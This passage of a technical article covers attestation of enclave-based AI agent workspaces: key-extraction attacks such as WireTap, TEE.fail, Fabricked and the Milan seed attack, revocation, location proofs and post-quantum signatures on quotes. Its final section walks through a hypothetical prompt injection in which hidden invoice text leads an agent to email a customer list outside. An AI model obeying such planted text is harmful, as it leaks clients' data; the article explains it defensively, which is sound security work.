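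| Milan seed extraction (2026) | Root on the host, and its firmware | None | The seed of all the chip's attestation keys | AMD EPYC 7003 (Milan) | "No action necessary" on the final stage |

### Keys read from the memory bus

A server's processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. An attacker can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot and record all the data that passes between them. The recording is encrypted, but *TEE Anchor* explains that the encryption on current servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

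An attacker can therefore recognise data without decrypting it. For example, a program might calculate a signature by choosing one of 16 known values at each step, based on four bits of the private key. An attacker who has learned which ciphertext stands for which value can watch the choices and work out the key. Intel's older enclaves for desktop computers did not have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

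Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University exploited this on servers with DDR4 memory in an attack called WireTap. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, they also used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data in enclaves, and received the seed that protects the network's secrets.

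TEE.fail, by some of the same researchers, extended the method to DDR5 memory and TDX. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for far less from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack takes three minutes according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), or about 15 minutes according to the Ritual survey.

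The stolen Intel key certifies a machine's attestation keys, so anyone who holds it can certify a new attestation key and use that to sign any SGX or TDX quote. The machine it was stolen from had every available update and Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". According to the Ritual survey, the team forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification as "UpToDate".

On AMD, Chuang and colleagues report using TEE.fail to extract only signing keys that belonged to software inside a confidential VM. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk also lists AMD attestation keys among the things extracted, which the paper does not report. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but this does not protect against a probe on the memory bus. An agent workspace could lose its TLS key to such a probe while its attestation quote remained accurate.

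In its announcement about the work of Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, as it explains in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel has also indicated that new microcode cannot repair the encryption engine, so the affected processors will probably stay vulnerable until they are retired.

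### Why one leaked key affects every client

A verifier normally accepts any attestation key whose certificate chains to the chipmaker's root key. It checks that the chip is genuine, but not that it is the chip the client rented. An attacker who extracts a key from their own server can therefore forge quotes that are accepted by clients of a workspace in a guarded data centre.

An attacker can buy a supported server, extract its attestation key and divert the client to a machine with no enclave, all without physical access to the real workspace. Better physical security at the client's provider would not prevent this, because the attacker can use a key from the least protected chip that the client's policy accepts.

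### Fabricked: a false start for SEV-SNP

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that prepares a server to load its operating system. AMD treats both as untrusted, so the attack falls within its threat model.

SEV-SNP keeps a table in memory that records who may use each page. A separate security processor on the chip fills in this table when SEV-SNP starts. The processor's writes travel over Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip, and the untrusted UEFI sets some of the routing rules. Schlüter and colleagues found that a malicious host could misroute the writes so that they never reached memory. SEV-SNP then started normally with a table that the host had written.

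A host that controlled the table could read and change a VM's memory, run the VM in debug mode and forge attestation reports. The researchers tested this on a single Zen 5 server they owned. They did not test rented machines, because cloud providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have ruined someone else's server.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. It mentions only a threat to integrity, although the researchers also broke confidentiality. AMD attributes the flaw to some Zen 5 products but lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series as well as the 9005. Most server fixes came out in November and December 2025, about four months before AMD disclosed the flaw.

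Infinity Fabric may need more repairs of this kind. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a second attack, in which the hypervisor changes the addresses of internal devices and makes the security processor write values the attacker chose.

### How new firmware restores trust

Once a fix exists, a client has to distinguish a patched machine from an unpatched one with a forged report. AMD's first confidential VMs had one permanent attestation key per chip, so an attacker could install old firmware, exploit a known bug to steal the key, and then sign reports listing the latest firmware version.

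SEV-SNP gives each firmware version its own key. The chip contains a secret root seed S, and versions run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the secret for version v is the seed hashed 255 − v times:

K<sub>v</sub> = H<sup>255−v</sup>(S)

Version 3 receives S hashed 252 times, and version 4 receives S hashed 251 times. Firmware with version 4's secret can hash it once more to get version 3's, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 4's secret from version 3's. AMD issues a certificate for each chip and version. If version 3 has a bug that exposes its key, clients can make the stolen key useless by requiring version 4. The real scheme repeats this for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode.

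This should work against Fabricked, which corrupts a table but doesn't extract the seed. AMD tells verifiers to require an SNP firmware version of at least 5 on the EPYC 9005 series, 28 on the 8004 and 9004, and 29 on the 7003. On the 7003 they should also check a bit that marks the fix.

The client has to take the version from AMD's certificate, because an attacker with an old key can write any version number in the report. According to thenote.app's summary of the security audit, Meta's Private Inference system for WhatsApp, which processes messages with AI inside enclaves, at first trusted the patch level reported by the firmware instead. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that the vulnerabilities the auditors found were enough to break WhatsApp's privacy model, and that Meta has patched them.

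Intel's attestation keys also change with each security update, and its verification service reports whether a platform is up to date. But this helps clients recover from a stolen key only if an update fixes the flaw that exposed it. TEE.fail extracted its key from a fully updated machine, so a client could not have avoided the attack by requiring newer firmware.

### Milan: when the root seed leaks

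Shen and Qin (2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*) broke the version scheme itself on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs root access to the host and the ability to replace its firmware. They replaced the firmware through the server's management controller, without opening the case.

The attack started from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, which lets an attacker run code on the security processor under old firmware. AMD cannot change the flawed code after manufacture, and Milan cannot block the old firmware, so a malicious host can always go back to it. AMD responded by raising the version number. An attacker could still run the old firmware but would learn only the old version's secret, and careful clients would reject that version's signatures.

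Shen and Qin then obtained the root seed, S. The chip stores it in fuses, which are tiny links that hold data permanently. AMD had blocked the firmware from reading these fuses but not from writing to them, and the researchers found two independent ways to recover the seed using this write access. Anyone who has S can calculate K<sub>v</sub> for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. A client that requires the newest firmware will then accept a report from a machine running the attacker's firmware.

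AMD said in April 2026 that the seed extraction required no action because it depends on the earlier attack, which exploits an already disclosed flaw. The extraction does depend on that attack, but AMD's answer is unconvincing because its 2021 fix relied on the seed staying secret from anyone running code under old firmware. Shen and Qin showed that such code can extract the seed. Most of the fixes they suggest involve the hardware or its permanent boot code, so they would mainly help future chips.

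Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra check that stops its first stage. In 2021, other researchers had already extracted seeds from chips up to Milan's generation by disturbing their power supply, but that required physical access. Now that a software attack exists, a client should stop accepting Milan processors for valuable secrets unless it trusts everyone who has controlled the server.

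### When revocation works

If a newer version cannot restore trust in a chip, the maker can add the chip's certificate to a public revocation list. A verifier that downloads the list will then reject every quote signed under that certificate. This works well when researchers report a stolen key or a thief publishes one.

A stolen attestation key is hard to detect if the thief uses it carefully. A forged quote carries a valid signature made with a real chip's key, so a single client can't tell that it is forged. A large verification service might notice the same chip identifier in two places at once, but an attacker could make this less likely by using the key sparingly against a few valuable targets.

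A chip maker could also revoke a whole generation of processors without knowing which keys had leaked. That would lock out every honest customer with such a server, and for TEE.fail it would affect several generations of Intel's server processors. Chip makers are unlikely to do this for attacks they consider out of scope. Clients can, with less disruption, refuse a generation themselves or accept only particular machines.

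### Whether physical attacks should count

*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, published on a forum run by the blockchain company Flashbots, sides with the makers. It puts "attacks" in quotation marks when discussing WireTap, arguing that these products' security models never included physical access. Schneier rejects this defence and says physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

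Civil liberties groups have applied the criticism to AI in messaging apps. The ACLU argues that enclaves do not reliably keep data confidential from a well-resourced attacker with access to the hardware, and that in WhatsApp's case the biggest concern is an insider at Meta. dkg, who also wrote on the subject for the ACLU, says in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that anyone who wants AI in a chat should start by running it on their own devices. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also consider AI on the device less worrying. They question whether enclaves on a company's servers solve the problem when the device is too weak to run the AI itself.

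Intel and AMD describe their products accurately, but operators promise more than the chipmakers do. According to Trail of Bits, Meta designed Private Inference so that not even Meta could read the messages. But Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against the physical attacks that Meta's technicians could carry out. Clients who rent an agent workspace face the same problem. If the firmware is sound, the enclave protects the workspace from an intruder who has broken into the provider's software, but clients still have to trust the provider's staff and the physical security of its buildings.

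A physical attack inside a large data centre is harder than the price suggests. Someone has to get equipment past guards and cameras, install it on a running server and remove it, and several people may notice. The greater risk there may be a legal order. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points to US national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The paper speculates that a government could compel the cloud operator to give access and the processor maker to hand over keys. Handing over keys is at least technically possible for Intel, since CENSUS found that Intel can recover a server's certification key.

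AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that requires physical access and is outside the threat model, but AMD fixed it anyway as an extra precaution. On Milan, the update did not change the bootloader's version number, so a client has to check a separate bit to tell whether a machine has the fix. The argument that physical attacks are out of scope does not apply to Fabricked or the Milan attack, since neither requires physical access to the server.

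### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

Even if physical attacks remain possible for years, a client can at least check who physically controls the machine. A TDX quote alone does not show this. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, and the Ritual survey notes that anyone could run it on a TDX server at home and get a quote that looks like one from Google's cloud. The client also needs a signature from the operator, such as the one from Google's virtual TPM that dstack requires.

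Several schemes supply such a signature without a TPM.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation | A prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Witnesses have to check each processor |

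VLEK is an alternative attestation key that AMD issues through the provider, so its certificate names the provider. Shen and Qin note that the ordinary versioned key protects the channel over which the chip receives the VLEK. A stolen Milan seed might therefore expose the VLEK too, although they did not demonstrate this.

The other three schemes use a permanent or long-lived identifier for each processor. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for its processor's identifier. The client verifies the quote as usual, then checks that the organisation has vouched for the same chip. A key stolen from a garage server fails this check because the maker's certificate ties it to that server's identifier. On AMD the identifier also appears in the report, where a forger can write anything, so the client must check that it matches the one in the maker's certificate.

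The check added about 5 milliseconds to verification in tests with TDX. By comparison, Rezabek and colleagues measured about 300 milliseconds for a quote from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. Their design also ties the quote to the software on the host, while *TEE Anchor* identifies only the machine.

All these schemes depend on the organisation's guards and on its record of where each machine has been. A second-hand Milan server could be compromised even in a secure building, because a previous owner may have extracted the seed, and the buyer cannot replace it. Intel's processors have a factory reset that creates new platform keys, so the organisation should reset each Intel machine when installing it and then sign the new identifier. These measures would not stop a malicious operator, who could truthfully certify a server in its own data centre and then use the Milan attack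 on it.

### Lists of approved machines

A client can also accept only particular processors, as with the inventory of CPU and GPU pairs described earlier. Chuang and colleagues call this more restrictive than checking the location. In the Ritual survey, every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

A list works especially well for a workspace on a dedicated server, because it needs only one entry and excludes keys stolen from any other machine. On an ordinary cloud service, a VM may restart on a different server, so the list has to cover every machine the provider might use. It then gives about the same protection as proof of location.

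A list also makes revocation faster. An owner who suspects that a machine's key has leaked can remove the machine the same day, without having to convince Intel or AMD. Under Intel's ownership scheme, a factory reset also invalidates the old endorsement, because it changes the identifier the scheme uses. A client benefits only if it checks the endorsement, since a verifier that accepts any genuine chip may still accept the old key.

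The list does not protect against flaws in the machines on it. A client still has to require current firmware to exclude Fabricked, and should leave Milan machines off the list if it does not trust the operator.

### Quotes from two vendors

A client could also require quotes from processors made by two companies, so that a stolen Intel key alone is not enough. Whether this helps depends on what the client wants to protect.

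Running the same program on an Intel server and an AMD server can help integrity a lot. The client accepts the result only if both servers agree, so an attacker has to compromise both, as with the two halves of a hybrid key exchange. But this arrangement is worse for secrecy than a single server, because both machines hold the secret and an attacker needs to compromise only one. If each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of a leak rises to 9.75%. The Ritual survey makes the same distinction about adding more operators to a network.

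The two chances are also unlikely to be independent, because one operator may own both servers and TEE.fail's equipment works on the memory of both Intel and AMD processors. A second vendor adds more protection if a different company runs the second server in a different building.

Comparing results is awkward for an AI agent because two runs of the same language model often produce different text and then different actions. Comparison is easier for the fixed programs around the agent, such as the one that checks whether a tool call obeys the policy. For example, two servers could each check a proposed payment, and the bank could require a signature from both.

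Secrets have to be handled differently, so that neither server has the whole secret. For example, the client could choose a random value A of the same length as an API key K, then send A to the Intel server and K ⊕ A to the AMD server, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Each share alone reveals nothing about K. But most online services require the complete key with every request, and whichever machine joins the shares becomes a single point of failure. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by letting the servers compute on their shares without joining them, but it adds delay and network traffic, so it is more practical for signing a payment than for running a language model.

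## Post-quantum signatures for attestation: the TPM, Keylime and the processor makers

TEE.fail and the Milan attack give an attacker the keys of one chip at a time. An attacker with a large quantum computer could instead compute the processor maker's private key from the public key the maker publishes in its root certificate. Hybrid key exchange doesn't prevent this, because it protects the traffic, not the signature on the quote.

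The TPM standard now supports one of the signature algorithms that resist quantum computers. The processor makers have announced much more about using such algorithms to protect their firmware than to sign quotes.

### Forging a quote with a quantum computer

Suppose an attacker wants to pass off an ordinary computer as an Intel TDX workspace.

1. The attacker downloads Intel's root certificate and uses Shor's algorithm to compute the private key from the public key in it.
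2. With that private key, the attacker issues certificates for a chip that does not exist, choosing its identifier and giving it the latest patch level.
3. The attacker creates an attestation key and certifies it with the imaginary chip's key.
4. A client connects and sends a nonce. The attacker writes a quote with the measurements the client expects and puts a hash of the nonce and the attacker's own TLS key in the report data.
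5. The attacker signs the quote, and every check passes.

Only the first step needs a quantum computer, and the attacker can finish it long before the client connects.

The usual defences against stolen keys fail here. Revocation doesn't help because the attacker can invent another chip. If the client requires current firmware or accepts only approved machines, the attacker can put the required version or an approved machine's identifier in the forged certificate. If the client instead remembers each machine's exact public key, the attacker can run Shor's algorithm on that key too.

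The server's ordinary certificate still helps if it uses a post-quantum signature, unless a broker releases the certificate's private key to any machine with a valid quote.

All the main platforms are exposed. ECDSA is the standard elliptic-curve signature, and P-256 and P-384 are its 256-bit and 384-bit curves.

| Platform | Signature on the quote | Certificates above it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | ECDSA P-256 | ECDSA P-256 |
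| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA P-384 | 4,096-bit RSA |
| NVIDIA H100 | ECDSA P-384 | ECDSA P-384 |
| AWS Nitro | ECDSA P-384 | ECDSA P-384 |
| Arm CCA | ECDSA P-384 for the realm's part | Chosen by the chip's manufacturer, ECDSA in Arm's reference firmware |

The AMD entry for the quote matches Google's *abi.go*, part of an open-source library for reading SEV-SNP reports. Intel's chain would probably be broken first, because attacking its 256-bit curve takes a smaller quantum computer than attacking AMD's 384-bit curve. Shor's algorithm needs roughly three times as many steps on the longer curve, which would delay an attacker only briefly.

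### How ML-DSA signs

ML-DSA relies on the same kind of lattice problem as ML-KEM, so the toy key from the ML-KEM example also works here. The public numbers are a = 23 and t = 47, the secret is s = 2, the error is e = 1, and t = as + e. All arithmetic is again modulo 101.

1. The signer picks a random mask y = 10 and computes w = ay = 230, which leaves 28. It keeps only the tens digit, 2.
2. It hashes the message together with that digit to get a challenge c. Suppose c = 3.
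3. It computes z = y + cs = 16. The signature is the pair (c, z).
4. The verifier computes az − ct = 368 − 141 = 227, which leaves 25. The tens digit is 2 again, so hashing it with the message gives 3 and the signature is valid.

The verifier's 25 differs from the signer's 28 by ce = 3, which is too little to change the tens digit. If a mask would make the digit change, the signer starts again with a new one. It also starts again if z is close to the edge of its permitted range, because such values would gradually reveal s.

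The verifier accepts only a small z. Without that rule, anyone could pick a tens digit, compute c and find a matching z by division. In the real algorithm, z is a long list of numbers that all have to be small, and finding such a list without the secret is a lattice problem.

### TPM 2.0 version 185

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, announced version 185 of TPM 2.0 in March 2026. This version lets a TPM use ML-DSA for its attestation keys and ML-KEM for its endorsement key, the chip's permanent identity.

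A TPM needs both changes. Before certifying a new attestation key, a certificate authority encrypts a secret to the endorsement key, and the TPM reveals the secret only if it also holds the attestation key. If the endorsement key were still RSA, an attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could decrypt the secret and get a certificate for an attestation key that had never been inside a TPM.

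TPMs have traditionally signed a short hash of a message, but the new ML-DSA commands sign the whole message. Software can pass the message to the TPM in pieces, so its size does not matter.

Chips will take longer. In *Q-Day survival guide*, a June 2026 talk for the software company Red Hat, Savage said that the reference code for version 185 was unfinished and that manufacturing would follow it. A cloud provider could move faster because its virtual TPMs are software. If Google used ML-DSA to sign and certify the virtual TPM quotes that dstack requires alongside Intel's, an outsider who forged the Intel quote would still lack a valid one from Google.

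### Post-quantum quotes in Keylime

Keylime is an open-source system that repeatedly attests machines through their TPMs. Its "agent" is a small program on each machine that collects quotes, not an AI agent. *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation*, by Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy, describes a version that signs quotes with ML-DSA-87, the largest parameter set in the standard.

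The researchers at the Politecnico di Torino could not buy a TPM that supported ML-DSA, so they ran a software version in Arm TrustZone, an older kind of enclave common in phones and small devices. Linux hashes programs and files as it loads them and adds the hashes to one of the TPM's registers, so the quotes also cover software that starts after boot.

| Algorithm | Creating an attestation key | Producing a quote | Signature size |
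|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 15.97 s | 0.72 s | 256 bytes |
| ECDSA P-256 | 12.72 s | 0.28 s | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 11.86 s | 0.72 s | 4,627 bytes |

In tests by Vaccaro and colleagues, a quote signed with ML-DSA-87 took no longer than one signed with RSA, but about 2.6 times as long as one signed with ECDSA, which the processor makers use. Their conclusion that ML-DSA-87 adds no overhead in time therefore holds only for the comparison with RSA. The tests ran on an emulated board on a laptop, so the times are a poor guide to a real chip. The comparison still suggests that signing speed is unlikely to prevent adoption.

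Storage may be a bigger problem for a TPM, which has very little memory. An ML-DSA-87 private key takes 4,896 bytes, compared with 32 for ECDSA P-256. A chip could instead store the 32-byte seed from which ML-DSA generates its keys, but it would have to regenerate the private key before signing.

This work includes an enclave, attestation and post-quantum signatures on the quotes. It does not cover confidential VMs, GPUs, AI agents or a post-quantum connection to the client. Because it uses an emulated board, it also cannot test a manufacturer's certificate chain.

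### Post-quantum firmware is not a post-quantum quote

The maker signs each firmware release once, and every processor checks that signature at startup with a public key fixed in its hardware. The machine itself signs attestation quotes, perhaps thousands a day, and a remote client checks them.

In *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) recommend different signature algorithms for firmware and attestation. Hash-based signatures such as LMS and XMSS suit firmware because their security depends only on well-studied hash functions. Their one-time keys must never be reused, but this rule is easier to follow for firmware because the maker signs few releases and can keep careful records. Attestation needs both fast signing and fast verification, which favours lattice-based schemes.

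Post-quantum firmware checks stop an attacker from computing the maker's firmware key, signing malicious firmware and using it to read a chip's secrets. But they do not prevent an attacker from forging a quote on a laptop, because that forgery involves no genuine chip.

Announcements often leave it unclear which job they mean.

| Maker | What it has announced | Are quotes included? |
|---|---|---|
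| Intel | Post-quantum checks on processor microcode in Xeon 6 servers, and post-quantum algorithms "across the full stack" of new platforms by 2030 | Not specified |
| AMD | Post-quantum algorithms in the root of trust of its new Venice server processors | Not specified |
| NVIDIA | Software tools for running post-quantum algorithms | No public date for confidential computing as of June 2026 |

In its platform security report, Intel (2026) describes protection against data being recorded now and decrypted later as complete, and firmware signing as nearly complete. That protection comes from longer keys for symmetric encryption, such as memory encryption. Intel is still working on the new standards for digital signatures and key exchange. The roadmap does not mention attestation quotes, although "full stack" ought to include them. Intel's *Securing the Future* says the company is also building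 post-quantum algorithms into SPDM, which could eventually help secure the connection to a GPU.

Savage found no published timeline for Intel's root of trust, but reported that a keynote speaker had promised the day before that all Intel products would fully transition by 2029.

According to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, the first servers with AMD's Venice processors were due in the last quarter of 2026, and the processors' root of trust supports 4,096-bit RSA and post-quantum algorithms. "Root of trust" often refers to the part of the chip that checks firmware. Venice could therefore use post-quantum algorithms to check firmware and still sign its SEV-SNP reports with an elliptic curve, so a buyer would have to ask AMD how the reports are signed.

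#### Whether existing servers can be upgraded

Savage concludes that all current confidential-computing hardware will need replacing within two to four years, because software and firmware updates cannot fix everything in it. That may overstate the problem for attestation quotes. On Intel servers, an enclave signs the quotes, and Intel can update the enclave's code. AMD's firmware derives each attestation key by hashing a secret seed, and Shor's algorithm does not threaten that step. In principle, either company could derive an ML-DSA key from the secrets already in the chip and issue a new certificate for it, if its security processor had enough memory.

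Such an update would stop an attacker from forging quotes without a chip. But if a chip's permanent startup code checks firmware with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, an operator with a quantum computer could still load malicious firmware. The operator could use that firmware to extract the new key's secret, much as Shen and Qin did on Milan. The update would therefore help most when the client trusts the operator. Neither company mentions such an update in its announcements.

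### The effect of larger signatures

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 bytes | 666 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |

FN-DSA, formerly called Falcon, is another lattice scheme. Its signatures are much shorter, and D'Onghia and Lioy cite a comparison in which it was the most efficient choice for attestation. But NIST has not published the final standard, and FN-DSA depends on floating-point hardware that small chips often lack.

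An AMD report is 1,184 bytes in total, so even an ML-DSA-44 signature would not fit in the current format. AMD would need a new format, and every program that reads the reports would have to change.

Certificates grow too, because each contains a public key and a signature. If a quote comes with two certificates below the maker's root, the three signatures and two public keys take up 320 bytes with ECDSA P-256 and 13,831 bytes with ML-DSA-65. A GPU like the H100, with four certificates below the root, would need about 24 KB with ML-DSA-65. For a rack of 72 GPUs, the total could reach 1.75 MB, although GPUs of the same model could share the upper certificates.

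These amounts are easy to send over a data-centre network. Even if a workspace sent a new quote every minute, as in the continuous checks that Spina and colleagues propose, the ML-DSA-65 signatures would total less than 5 MB a day. A client can also store the certificates instead of downloading them each time.

### Signing less often

A service that monitors thousands of machines has more reason to use fewer signatures. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that signs many reports at once. The protocol is designed for the small computers that control industrial equipment, which often stay in use for decades.

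1. A central server uses ML-KEM to agree on a secret key with each device.
2. The device sends reports, each with a 16-byte authentication code computed from the secret key. This takes a few microseconds.
3. The server checks each code and adds the report to a Merkle tree, a structure in which a single hash covers many records.
4. After k reports, the server signs the top hash with ML-DSA-65 and saves the batch to disk. Each signed batch is a checkpoint.

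On a Raspberry Pi 5, the server's processing time per report in microseconds was about

2.81 + (signing time + disk-writing time) / k

When the server signed and saved every report separately, each took 4,354 microseconds. Batching 4,096 reports per checkpoint cut this to 4.96 microseconds, a factor of 878. Most of the saving came from writing to disk less often. Without the disk log, batching cut the time per report by a factor of 90.

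The disadvantage is that a missing report can go unnoticed until the next checkpoint. If each workspace reports once a minute, 4,096 workspaces fill a 4,096-report checkpoint every minute, but a single workspace takes almost three days to fill one.

An authentication code also can't prove to an outsider which device made a report, because the server has the same key and could have forged the report. AMORT-V1 therefore adds a second code, computed with a key that only the device knows. The device reveals this key after the server has signed the checkpoint, when it is too late to change the report.

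Das and colleagues assume that the measuring software on each device is honest, and the protocol does not tie that software to the hardware. An agent workspace would still need a quote with a post-quantum signature to show that its ML-KEM key belongs to an enclave. AMORT-V1 could reduce the number of such quotes.

For a single workspace, signing takes little time. An ML-DSA-65 signature took about a quarter of a millisecond on the Raspberry Pi. Hashing a 355 MB software installation took 392 milliseconds, about 1,500 times as long.

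### Composite signatures

A composite signature is a pair of signatures on the same message, one classical and one post-quantum, that must both verify. On a quote, it could look like this:

(ECDSA signature of label ‖ quote, ML-DSA signature of label ‖ quote)

The label names the combination, so nobody can take one signature out of the pair and present it as an ordinary signature. The verifier must also reject a quote that has only one of the two signatures. Otherwise an attacker could forge the ECDSA signature and leave out the ML-DSA one. With ECDSA P-256 and ML-DSA-65, the pair is 3,373 bytes, 2% more than ML-DSA-65 alone.

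The classical half protects quotes if someone breaks ML-DSA before a large quantum computer exists. New schemes sometimes fail. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key exchange, and NIST dropped it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. HAWK is not used in production, and ML-DSA has had much more scrutiny. But Anthropic's later lattice research also weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, though it did not produce a practical break.

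Replacing a broken signature scheme in a processor may take years, so the extra 64 bytes seem worth adding. According to Savage, CNSA 2.0 does not allow combinations of classical and post-quantum algorithms, so a chip for national security systems may also need a mode that uses ML-DSA-87 alone.

#### Why wrapping an old quote does not fix it

A workspace developer can't change how the chip signs its quotes, but could add a post-quantum signature in software. A program in the enclave would create an ML-DSA key, put a hash of the public key in the report data, obtain a classical quote and sign the whole quote with ML-DSA. The client would receive two signatures, as with a composite.

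The second signature adds no security if the client first learns of the ML-DSA key from that quote. An attacker who can forge the quote can create an ML-DSA key on a laptop, put its hash in the report data and sign the result, and both signatures would verify. In a real composite, the maker certifies both of the chip's keys, and each certificate up to the root also has both kinds of signature.

A virtual TPM inside a confidential VM has the same problem. It could follow version 185 and sign with ML-DSA, but if the only evidence that it runs in an enclave is a quote with a classical signature, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge that quote and run the TPM outside the enclave.

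A software key does help a client that learned it early. If a client checks a workspace's quote in 2027, before anyone can forge one, and stores the ML-DSA public key, the workspace can prove in later connections that it still holds the private key. A quantum computer can't forge that proof. This works as long as the enclave keeps running and keeps the key secret. If the VM moves or restarts without its key, the client needs a new quote and must again trust the maker's classical signature.

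The verifier's result also needs a post-quantum signature. Savage notes that Trustee, which checks evidence and releases keys for the Confidential Containers project, signs its tokens with elliptic-curve cryptography and encrypts keys with RSA. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge one of these tokens without having to forge the quote. Trustee is software, so its developers don't need new chips to change it, but they are waiting for standard post-quantum token formats.

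### How soon the signatures have to change

Forging quotes is a later threat than recording traffic, but a server bought in 2027 may still be running in 2033. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the NSA warns some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. According to Otto, the agency also tells organisations to identify equipment they cannot patch.

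Savage points out that nobody will know when forgery begins, because a forged signature looks exactly like a real one. An attacker with the first suitable quantum computer would also have good reason to keep it secret.

Stored quotes need attention even sooner. A hospital might keep them to show auditors which build of an agent handled its patients' records. Once forgery is possible, a quote dated 2026 no longer proves anything, because somebody could have forged it later. The hospital can prevent this by having an independent party sign and date a hash of each quote with a post-quantum algorithm while the classical signature is still secure. Wrapping works here because the outer signature only has to prove that the quote existed on that date.

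Official deadlines begin in January 2027.

| Date | Rule or plan |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must follow CNSA 2.0 |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems |
| End of 2030 | National security systems must phase out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0. Federal agencies must have moved key exchange for their most valuable systems |
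| End of 2031 | Federal agencies must have moved signatures for those systems |
| 2035 | NIST plans to disallow RSA and ECDSA after this date |

The separate federal dates for key exchange and signatures come from Savage's summary of the June 2026 executive order. Otto gives a single deadline of 2030. The 2035 date comes from a NIST draft that Vaccaro and colleagues cite.

The first date is a problem for confidential computing because CNSA 2.0 requires ML-DSA-87 for general-purpose signatures. Today's processors sign their quotes with elliptic-curve keys, so the quotes do not seem to comply. Savage adds that SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt memory with 128-bit AES keys, which the rules also exclude. He stresses that this is a compliance problem and not a vulnerability.

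The announcement of 5 December 2026 makes the timing harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The US post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics, and the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

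Since the companies name no algorithm, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any of the signatures on quotes. If they do, an attacker might eventually forge quotes with ordinary computers, and estimates of when a large quantum computer will arrive would be of little use in predicting how long the signatures will last. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, so this is a reason to hurry new hardware but not to abandon attestation today. They also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research.

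Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* had backed the US government's call for a faster transition. Its eight signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Amazon runs the certificate chain for Nitro, so it can replace those signatures without waiting for Intel or AMD. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Arm are not among the signatories. This doesn't mean they oppose the transition, but the cloud companies that signed cannot replace these makers' root keys. Buyers of servers for agent workspaces in 2027 should ask for a written commitment that attestation quotes, as well as firmware, will move to post-quantum signatures.

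## Attested agents that misbehave: Proof-of-Guardrail and behaviour checks

Even an unforgeable attestation quote does not show how an agent will react to hostile text in a web page, file or tool reply.

### Prompt injection inside an enclave

Suppose an agent in an attested workspace is summarising invoices. One of them contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the customer list to an outside address.

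1. The client checks the quote, finds the measurements it expects and sends its files.
2. The agent opens the invoice. The hidden sentence joins the user's request in the model's context, which is all the text the model works from.
3. The model treats the sentence as part of its task and calls the email tool.
4. The workspace sends the customer list over an encrypted connection.

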